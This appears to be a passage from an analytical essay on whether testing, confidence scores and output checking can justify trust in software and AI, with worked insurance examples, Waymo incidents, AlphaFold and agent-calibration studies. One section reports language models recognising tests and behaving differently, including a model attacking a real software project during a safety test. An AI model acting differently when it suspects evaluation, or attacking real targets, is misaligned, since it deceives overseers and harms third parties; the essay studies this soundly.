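At NASA, Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers should expect to wait 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for a single failure (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993). Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

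Testers can feed some software inputs much faster than it receives them in normal use. If a program normally receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives a wait of only 16 days. Flight-control software already receives ten or more inputs every second, so faster testing would save little time. An insurance system is closer to the first case because a computer can process years of claims in an afternoon, but the clerk who checks the answers cannot work any faster.

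Testers normally fix each fault they find, but faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with records from a command-and-control system. After the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the early bugs in another program and projected that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

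Combining several less reliable programs doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone has to show that they fail independently. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

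Both papers conclude that testing alone cannot establish ultra-high reliability. Standards bodies had already allowed for this. The airliner software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote prescribes good practice instead of a numerical failure rate, because its writers had no method they trusted to measure one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

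Testing can still support more modest reliability targets. British guidelines for nuclear power stations don't let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so any greater reliability has to come from separate safety mechanisms. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, and that many tests are feasible. An insurer that can tolerate a 1% error rate needs even fewer tests, and it can rely on a random sample without knowing how the system fails.

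### What knowledge of the design adds

Knowledge of how a system works can reduce the amount of testing it needs. Littlewood and Strigini show how much work such knowledge has to do at high levels of reliability. They begin with an observer who knows nothing about the system and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of a further *t* hours without one at

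*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Running for 1,000 hours without failure justifies only even odds that a system will last another 1,000 hours, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will last another million.

Suppose the observer wants even odds that the system will last a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. The rest of the confidence has to come from what the observer believed before the test. In one of their examples, the observer must already think it 46% likely that the system will last that long, and the test raises this only to 50%. A sceptic who did not share that initial belief would have no reason to accept the 50% figure.

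Engineers might base such a belief on the past success of their methods. If ten earlier products built in the same way all met the requirement, and the engineers knew nothing else, they should put the chance that the next one will meet it at only 11/12, even on the generous assumption that it resembles the old ones in every way that matters. A mathematical proof can give stronger support, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

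Design knowledge is most useful when it lets one test cover many cases. An engineer who has seen a beam carry 100 tonnes need not test it with 50, because in the well-understood theory of beams, lighter loads are easier to carry. Software rarely has this continuity, so a program that handles payments of 1,000 and 3,000 correctly may still fail at 2,000. Machine-learned systems can be just as erratic, as the barely altered panda photograph showed, and they lack the readable instructions that let programmers reason about ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore regard testing without this kind of design knowledge as insufficient "for anything more than everyday risks".

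Even partial knowledge of how a system might fail can reduce the testing needed. Suppose an insurer suspects that a system mishandles claims in foreign currencies, which make up one claim in 10,000. If it sampled all claims at random, it would need 3 million correct decisions to show that errors affect fewer than one claim in a million. Instead, it could collect 300 foreign-currency claims. If the system decides all of them correctly, its error rate on such claims is below about 1%, and 1% of one in 10,000 is one in a million. For this one source of error, 300 well-chosen tests establish the same limit as 3 million random ones, but they provide no evidence about conditions the insurer hasn't thought of.

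### How far must a driverless car drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars. At the time, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the report mentions neither of the 1993 papers, which had addressed a similar problem for aircraft.

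A fleet that drives that far will probably not have a perfect record, and its makers will want to show that it is safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Showing that takes many more miles. The table gives the distances for deaths and for reported injuries.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 |
| Miles without one, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million |
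| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row allows for a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement. If deaths fell by only 5%, the test would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale, and that they need other evidence, such as simulations and pilot schemes.

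Common events are much easier to measure than rare, serious ones, so a company can collect excellent evidence about injuries while knowing rather little about deaths.

### Waymo's record and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo now has far more miles than any company had in 2016. According to the company's comparison, reported in Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), its cars had 841 fewer crashes that caused injuries over 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together, these figures imply about 1,026 such crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo's cars. Chance might shift a count of 185 by 30 or so in either direction, far too little to explain the gap.

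The benchmark is less certain. Waymo's figures imply 3.8 human injury crashes per million miles, about five times the national rate of reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used. Unreported injuries, different definitions and the difference between city streets and the whole road network probably explain much of the gap. Comparing Waymo's crashes with the national rate would give a result much less favourable to Waymo, so the choice of benchmark needs as much scrutiny as the crash count.

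An independent study covering about 50 million miles also favours Waymo, whose cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that the result was less favourable in Austin, so riders there should look for the local figure.

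*Driving to Safety* estimates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, but the 82% reduction it reports is in crashes that cause injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only begin to show that Waymo's cars were no more deadly. The reduction in injury crashes can't settle the question unless someone shows that injury crashes and deaths fall together.

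On 18 May 2026, Waymo vehicles drove into active freeway construction zones. The company recalled thousands of cars in June after several had driven past signs closing the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That week, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

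On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety", based on the cars' repeated intrusions into places where people were working. Waymo must show that it has fixed the problem before the department will lift the order. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, its second such halt of the year.

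Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo announced on 20 November. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, which Waymo had corrected with new software before it filed the notice. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and by the end of the month Waymo had no final remedy except to keep the cars off freeways.

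Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents, so nobody could have discovered the problem by studying its injury statistics. Eleven harmless incidents also don't show that driving into a closed lane is safe. With so few trials, the exact formula is better than the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound of about 24% on the chance of an injury per incident, at 95% confidence. Even this bound assumes that the incidents were independent, which is doubtful because three happened on one day.

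Passengers crossing a city can reasonably take comfort in the cars' overall record, because their trips resemble past ones. The record is much less useful to someone repairing a closed freeway lane at night, who needs to know what the cars do when they reach the cones.

The department needed to know only what form the failure took and roughly when it occurred, not why the cars entered the closures. That was enough to change the cars' operating domain, although the change also ruled out freeway trips that would have gone well. Waymo needed to know more because it wanted a correction that would let the cars return. People could still trust the cars on city streets, provided that nothing similar was going wrong there. The injury record is good evidence that no failure was hurting people often, but it cannot rule out one that by luck had not yet hurt anyone.

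### When conditions change

A test result describes how a system performs in particular surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to calculate its reliability at one site from tests at another. This matters for the rule of three, which assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will face later.

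Suppose a claims system always fails on a certain type of policy, which accounts for one claim in 5,000, and the insurer does not know this. The insurer tests 3,000 claims. There is about a 55% chance that the sample contains none of these policies, in which case the system makes no errors. The insurer then correctly concludes that the error rate is below 0.1%, since the true rate is 0.02%. Later it buys a smaller company, and this type of policy rises to 4% of its claims. The error rate is now 40 times the 0.1% bound, although the system has not changed and the insurer's statistics were correct.

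An insurer that knew about the policy could have predicted the new error rate before it signed the deal, but one that didn't know can only keep sampling. If it checks claims at random after the purchase, it will probably find an error within the first 75, since the new rate is 4% and the rule of three gives 3/75 = 4%. Continued sampling is therefore a fairly good substitute for foresight when errors are frequent and do little harm, but a poor one when a single failure is a disaster or the new conditions last only an afternoon.

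### When the system is updated

Changing the system has much the same effect as changing its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that the new fault may be arbitrarily worse. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. In some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Strictly speaking, every update resets the count of failure-free trials to zero unless someone can show that the change leaves most of the system's behaviour unaltered.

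That is easier to show for a program with separate parts than for a neural network, where retraining may alter any of the model's answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied the consequences in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a 2019 AAAI conference paper. People who work with a model learn when to rely on it. An update can make the model more accurate overall but wrong in cases it used to get right, and people then rely on it in those cases when they shouldn't. The researchers proposed measuring an update's *compatibility*, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right.

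An update that makes System B more accurate can still raise the insurer's costs. The insurer pays a clerk 10 to decide the 50 handwritten claims. Suppose an update enables the system to read handwriting but makes it fail on 30 typed claims that it used to get right. Accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, and compatibility is 920/950, or about 97%. If the insurer doesn't know that the failures have changed and keeps sending handwritten claims to the clerk, it still pays 10 and loses another 30 on the typed claims, so its costs quadruple.

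A sensible precaution is to run both versions on the same sample of claims and have the clerk read the cases where their answers differ. This takes much less work than checking everything again, but it will miss new errors on kinds of claims that aren't in the sample.

Waymo's trouble with closed lanes is more recent evidence that a correction may not hold, since it recurred after the corrective action that followed the incidents in May. The incident counts alone cannot show whether the old fault remained or the new software introduced another. The fleet also uses two generations of driving system, and Waymo keeps changing the software, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. Those miles are still evidence about the company's methods, but they are weaker evidence about its latest software.

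### When the system behaves differently under test

A system can also undermine a test by recognising it and behaving differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software deliberately written to recognise official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal about how people test AI systems.

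Repeating such tests doesn't help, because more trials only give a more precise estimate of how the system behaves in tests. Suppose an agent misbehaves on 5% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, 1,000 tests will produce about five failures, compared with about 50 in 1,000 real jobs. If it recognises every test, it will pass all 1,000, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, when the true rate is 5%.

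The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of independent experts wrote to inform governments, warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities might go undetected before release. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had attacked a real software project during one of its cybersecurity tests. When its researchers replayed the scenario, newer models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models are better behaved, or that they more often recognise tests and behave well when they do.

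Not all of the institute's results suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Telling the original model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less. The model may not have believed this, or the difference between a test and reality may have had little influence on its behaviour. A model's remark that it is in a test also does not prove that this belief changed its actions. To find out, researchers have to vary how realistic a scenario seems while keeping the task the same, and they can never be certain that they have removed every clue that it is a test.

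An insurer can more simply let the system decide ordinary claims, then have a clerk check a random sample of them. The sample is chosen only after the decisions are made, so nothing marks those claims as different when the system decides them. The sample therefore reflects real use, and the rule of three applies again as long as the system and the kind of claims it receives stay the same. But any errors will already have caused losses by the time the clerk finds them, so this works only where the insurer can absorb those losses.

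## Can a system's own confidence warn of its errors?

Nobody knows what the 50 claims that system C gets wrong have in common, but if the system gave them low confidence scores, the insurer could still send them to a clerk. Suppose 45 of the 50 get low scores, and so do 19 claims that the system decides correctly. The clerk reads 64 claims at 0.2 each and 5 errors get through at a cost of 1 each, so the insurer pays 17.8. It would pay the same if a program picked out system B's handwritten claims for the clerk with the same rates of error. On these costs, a warning is worth as much as a description of the failures if it picks out the errors equally well.

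### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a calibrated system states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers usually sort answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*, *N* is the total number of answers, *a*ᵢ is the share of the group's answers that are right, and *c*ᵢ is the group's average confidence.

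Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure pairs every right answer with every wrong one:

discrimination = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

This is the AUC that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used for chest X-rays, applied to confidence, so random confidence scores 0.5.

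Suppose a system states 95% confidence on every claim and is right on 95% of them. Its calibration error is 0, but its discrimination is only 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. The insurer learns only the average accuracy, which it already knew, and can't use the confidence scores to decide which claims to check.

Suppose another system states 99% confidence on 900 claims and 59% on the other 100, and is right on 891 and 59 of them respectively. Like the first system, it is perfectly calibrated and gets 50 claims wrong, but 41 of its errors are among the 100 low-confidence claims. Its discrimination is about 0.88. The clerk is worth paying when the chance of an error is above 20%, so the insurer sends the clerk every claim with confidence below 80%. The insurer pays 20 for the clerk and 9 for the remaining errors, or 29 instead of 50.

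Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If the second system stated 70% and 40% instead, the insurer's 80% rule would send every claim to the clerk. But after checking a sample, the insurer could read 70% as 99% and 40% as 59%, and apply the rule as before. Reinterpreting the scores wouldn't help with the first system, because it gives every claim the same score.

The Brier score measures both properties at once. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The first system scores 0.048 and the second 0.033. However, a system that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25, even though its confidence is no less informative than the first system's. A good Brier score may therefore just reflect high accuracy.

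### Declining to answer

A system with a useful confidence score can abstain, withholding the answers it is least confident about. If the second system abstains when its confidence is below 80%, it answers 90% of claims and gets 99% of those right, compared with 95% when it answers every claim. The first system can only abstain at random, so its accuracy stays at 95% however many claims it declines.

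Conformal prediction uses confidence scores to produce a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The insurer takes 999 past claims whose right decisions it knows. For each claim, it records a doubt score for the right decision, such as 1 minus the system's confidence in it. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the 950th as a cutoff. For a new claim, the set includes every decision whose doubt score is no higher than the cutoff. If the set includes both "pay" and "refuse", the claim goes to the clerk.

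In general, with *n* past claims and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(the set contains the right decision) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the old and new claims come from the same source in random order. The new claim's doubt is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and in 950 of them it is no higher than the cutoff. The guarantee holds however bad the system is, because a bad system produces more sets with both answers.

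But the guarantee holds on average over all claims, not for each kind of claim. Sets that were right for all 950 typed claims and wrong for all 50 handwritten ones would satisfy it. It also doesn't apply separately to the claims the insurer leaves to the system. If 200 of 1,000 sets contain both decisions, those sets cannot be wrong, so all 50 permitted errors could be among the other 800 claims, an error rate of 6.25%.

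An insurer worried about handwriting can calculate a separate cutoff for handwritten claims and get a separate guarantee for them. But it has to know which kinds of claim to separate, because conformal prediction does not identify them. Statisticians have proved that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

### AlphaFold's confidence score

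AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, has one of the most successful confidence scores. AlphaFold 3 generates a structure by starting with random noise and refining it step by step. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) warn in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that such a model may invent plausible-looking structure in disordered regions, which are stretches of protein with no fixed shape. Users cannot identify invented structure by looking for vague details, because the local details are sharp even where the network is uncertain about the atoms' positions.

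The developers greatly reduced the problem by training the model partly on an earlier version's predictions, in which disordered regions appear as long, loose loops. The model also gives each part of its prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Abramson and colleagues report that invented regions typically get very low scores, so some may score higher.

*Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf, 2025) describes AlphaFold's confidence score in two ways. According to the main text, AlphaFold generates several structures and the score reflects how well they agree. According to a footnote, part of the network learns from experimentally determined structures to predict the error.

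AlphaFold's own papers support the footnote. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report that small networks at the end of AlphaFold 2 compute the score for each amino acid. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that these networks learn to predict the share of short distances between atoms in the true structure that the predicted structure reproduces, averaged over several tolerances. For AlphaFold 3, the developers had the model generate whole structures during training, measured the errors, and trained the score on those measurements.

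The difference matters because agreement among samples measures only their variance. The protein cereblon, for example, has an open shape on its own and a closed one when certain molecules bind to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, including in all ten samples of the unbound protein, so a score based on agreement would have been high. A score trained on measured errors can in principle be low in cases that the model consistently gets wrong.

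*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) compared AlphaFold 2's confidence score with experimental results for 2.8 million amino acids in proteins the system had not trained on. The line of best fit almost exactly matched perfect calibration. The correlation was 0.73, so the score accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy.

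These were the developers' own tests. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) independently compared AlphaFold's predictions with structures determined from crystals. They measured the distance in ångströms (Å) between each amino acid's predicted and experimental positions. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

| Confidence score | Median error | Share of amino acids off by more than 2 Å |
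|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The confidence score separates good predictions from bad ones well, but a tenth of the amino acids in the top band are still off by more than 2 Å. By comparison, two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differ by 0.3 Å.

One of AlphaFold's confidence scores reflects only local accuracy, as *Fold or flop* points out. AlphaFold may predict both halves of a protein correctly but put them at the wrong angle to each other, which places many atoms far from their true positions. It has a separate score for errors of this kind. Biologists therefore need to know which kind of error a score indicates before they can rely on it.

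Errors were also as common among the amino acids that mattered most. About 7% of amino acids with scores of 70 or more had side chains that clearly conflicted with the experimental data. Terwilliger and colleagues found the same percentage among the 733 amino acids that the original papers on these proteins had singled out for discussion.

In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) tested 72 mostly disordered proteins and found that AlphaFold 3 gave some disordered regions high confidence scores. The scores barely changed across random seeds, so rerunning the model would not have exposed the false confidence. They classify 22% of amino acids as hallucinations, but this includes ordered regions where confidence was too low, so the figure doesn't show how often the scores fail to warn of an error.

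AlphaFold's developers had unusual advantages in building a confidence score. Biologists had already determined many protein structures by experiment, and the developers could use these to train and test the score. The physics of proteins also stays the same from year to year, unlike the claims an insurer receives. Even so, Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking important details by experiment.

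### Confidence in AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether AI agents can give similar warnings. They used 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The agents attempted two sets of tasks, with five runs per task. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers.

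Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the study used only the other 26. This made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that confidently completes a task correctly will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

The study divides reliability into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
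| Consistency | Run the same task five times | Agents often succeeded on some runs and failed on others |
| Robustness | Reword instructions, change data formats, make tools fail | Most agents coped with faulty tools and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, from 0 to 100 | Calibration improved in newer models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench |
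| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Anthropic's newer models were the best calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, but all the models were overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination on τ-bench improved in newer models, though from a very low level. For most models, abstaining on the τ-bench tasks where they were least confident raised accuracy no more than abstaining at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models' confidence was of some use for deciding when to abstain, but discrimination did not improve noticeably over time and was worse in some of the latest models.

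Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports overall discrimination scores from 0.54 to 0.75 for the 15 agents. The most accurate agent, which succeeded 80% of the time, scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

The tracker's predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score. The most accurate agent scored 0.81, but it would have scored 0.84 by stating 80% confidence every time. By the same calculation, only three of the 15 agents scored higher than they would have by always stating their average success rate. Better calibration in newer models therefore gives a company a more accurate estimate of the average success rate, but little help in choosing which jobs to check.

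Outcome consistency scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. System A, whose errors are entirely random, would score 0.81. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Low consistency also limits how useful a description of the failures could be. If an agent completes a task once and fails it the next time, a warning about the particular attempt could identify the failure, but a list of difficult tasks could not.

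Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each with only one set of supporting software. They also say that their choice of measures is partly subjective, that the language model that judges safety may be unreliable, and that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. The results on discrimination are also uncertain because they depend on few failures, since an agent that succeeds on 80% of τ-bench's 26 tasks fails on only about five.

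The study measured confidence simply by asking the agent, because ordinary users can't inspect a commercial model's internal state and seldom have the data to train a separate predictor of errors. AlphaFold's confidence score comes from such a predictor. The agents' poor discrimination therefore shows that their self-assessments are weak warnings, but leaves open whether someone could build a better one.

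### Would enough accuracy make warnings unnecessary?

Warnings matter less as errors become rarer. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from capability, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and equally accurate models can differ in whether people can identify the tasks they fail on. They concede that a model that is always right would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully state 100% confidence every time.

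This is also why they prefer predictable failures to rare, unpredictable ones. They state this preference without qualification in the main text, but in an appendix they say only that expected failures are "often preferable", which is easier to defend.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents working alone where the stakes are high would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate for the preference not to matter. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last, though they concede that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line.

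The required accuracy depends on what an error costs. If each error costs 1, 95% accuracy is enough, because system C's 50 errors cost the insurer less than the 200 it would pay a clerk to read every claim. If each error costs 1,000, a system that is 99.9% accurate still loses the insurer 1,000 per 1,000 claims, five times the price of the clerk. At 99.99% accuracy the expected loss falls to 100, and the clerk is no longer worth paying. The objection therefore holds for cheap errors well before models become perfect, but for expensive errors it can fail even at 99.9% accuracy.

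### Why language models guess

A language model could warn its users by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing discourage this. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 10% chance of guessing right gains an average of 0.1 points by guessing, so developers who aim for high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

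If a wrong answer lost 4 points instead, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 80%. The insurer should stop sending claims to the clerk at the same threshold. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. They think adding separate tests for hallucination would not be enough, because guessing would still raise models' scores on the main benchmarks.

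False statements can also arise before anyone grades the model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. "Calibrated" here describes the probabilities the model assigns to text, not the confidence it expresses to a user. Later training can reduce the falsehoods but makes the model somewhat less calibrated in this sense. The result does not rule out a system that declines to answer when it is unsure.

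Models differ in how often they decline to answer. One way to measure guessing is to take the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculate the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. This guessing rate differs from the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and declines 40. Its guessing rate is 60%, because it gave a wrong answer to 60 of the 100 questions it didn't answer correctly. Another model answers 450 correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 520, for a rate of about 5%. About 6% of each model's answers are wrong, so a user has equal reason to believe an answer from either. The second model warns the user by declining nearly every question it can't answer, but it leaves more than half of the questions unanswered.

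### When a warning can replace a map of failures

If an insurer has tested a confidence score on claims like the ones it now receives, it can rely on the score without knowing how the system fails. The score must also come in time for someone to act on it. A claim can wait for a clerk to review it, but if an agent reports low confidence only after sending a payment, the insurer can't use the warning to stop the payment. Rabanser and colleagues asked for confidence only after each task was over, so even a score that separated successes from failures well in their tests could not have prevented an irreversible mistake.

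The insurer also has to be able to afford the errors that system C's confidence score doesn't flag. The five it misses hardly matter if they cost 1 each. But if one of them could cost 1,000, the insurer needs to know what such an error would look like, which a high score can't show. For example, a classifier labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence, so a threshold of 80% or even 98% would have accepted the label.

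A description of the failures remains useful when circumstances change. An insurer that knows system B fails on handwriting can work out how many errors it will make with a new group of customers. System C may get new kinds of claim wrong without giving them low confidence scores, so the insurer has to test it again.

A good warning can also help people discover how a system fails. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that AlphaFold's low confidence scores identified disordered regions about as well as leading software designed for this, with an AUC of 0.897. They advise biologists to read a long stretch with scores below 50 as a prediction that the region is disordered, not as a structure. Similarly, the insurer could have its clerk look for a pattern in the claims on which system C is least confident.

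## Can checking the output replace knowledge of the failures?

If a clerk reads every claim that system C decides and corrects the wrong ones, the insurer doesn't need a confidence score or any knowledge of which claims C gets wrong. This kind of checking seems to be available for any system, however strange its errors, so it is probably the most serious alternative to the thesis that trust requires characterisable failure modes.

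An insurer that has a clerk check every decision relies on the clerk instead of the system. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the checks cost and how well the insurer understands the clerk's mistakes.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss the insurer can expect it to prevent:

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of checking one output, *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *L* is the loss from a wrong output. The clerk in the earlier examples never made a mistake, so *d* was 1. If checking a claim costs 0.2 and a wrong decision loses 1, that clerk is worth paying when *p* is above 20%. If the clerk catches only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 25%.

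Checkers also raise false alarms. Suppose a clerk catches every error but overturns 2% of correct decisions. Checking all of system C's claims then removes 50 errors and adds 19. If C were right on 99% of claims, the same clerk would remove 10 errors and add about 20, so the check would add more errors than it removed and would not be worth doing even if it were free.

The rule assumes that every error costs the same. When some errors are much worse than others, the insurer has to estimate what share of the *loss* a check prevents. If 49 of C's errors cost 1 each and the fiftieth costs 1,000, a clerk who catches only the 49 has found 98% of the errors but prevented less than 5% of the loss.

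### Looking for errors that have no known pattern

Nobody knows where C's errors are, so the clerk can only read claims at random. A sample of 100 will contain about 5 of the 50 errors, and the clerk would have to read all 1,000 claims to be sure of finding all 50. System B's errors are all on handwritten claims, which the insurer can send straight to the clerk.

| Claims the clerk reads | Cost | Errors found | Cost per error found |
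|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of C's, at random | 20 | About 5 | 4 |
| 500 of C's, at random | 100 | About 25 | 4 |
| All 1,000 of C's | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| B's 50 handwritten claims | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |

Finding each error costs a twentieth as much when the insurer knows the pattern. Without that knowledge, each extra claim the clerk reads has the same cost and the same expected benefit, so the insurer should check either all of C's claims or none. If a wrong decision costs less than 4, it should check none. If a wrong decision costs 10, the total cost is 500 for checking none, 350 for checking half and 200 for checking all.

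Reading a random sample can still be worth the cost if it reveals the failure mode. Suppose the clerk reads 100 of C's claims at a cost of 20, finds five errors, and notices that all five came in on the same garage's invoice template. If the other 45 errors are also on that template, and no other claims are, the clerk can find them for 9. The insurer then spends 29 to remove every error, when doing nothing would have cost 50.

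### Outputs that are easier to check than to produce

Checking the output can replace knowledge of the failures only when checking an answer takes less work than producing one. A clerk who checks a claim by deciding it again does all the work the system was meant to save, and if every claim needs this, the insurer might as well switch the system off.

Checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check works regardless of who or what suggested the numbers, or how often that source had been wrong before.

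Bloomfield and Rushby apply this reasoning to AI systems that produce plans, schedules, software or designs for physical objects. Engineers can accept a design, however the AI arrived at it, if it passes analysis by conventional tools they have good reason to trust. The same approach may work for some decisions. A lender's system might output an explanation, such as that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more, and a simple program could reject any decision whose explanation breaks the lender's policy. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such explanations can be manipulated.

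Their approach doesn't work if a design is too original for the tools to analyse, as a lopsided aeroplane might be for an aerodynamic simulator. In other areas, such as real-world strategy, there is no reliable way to analyse a proposal before trying it.

### What a proof checker verifies

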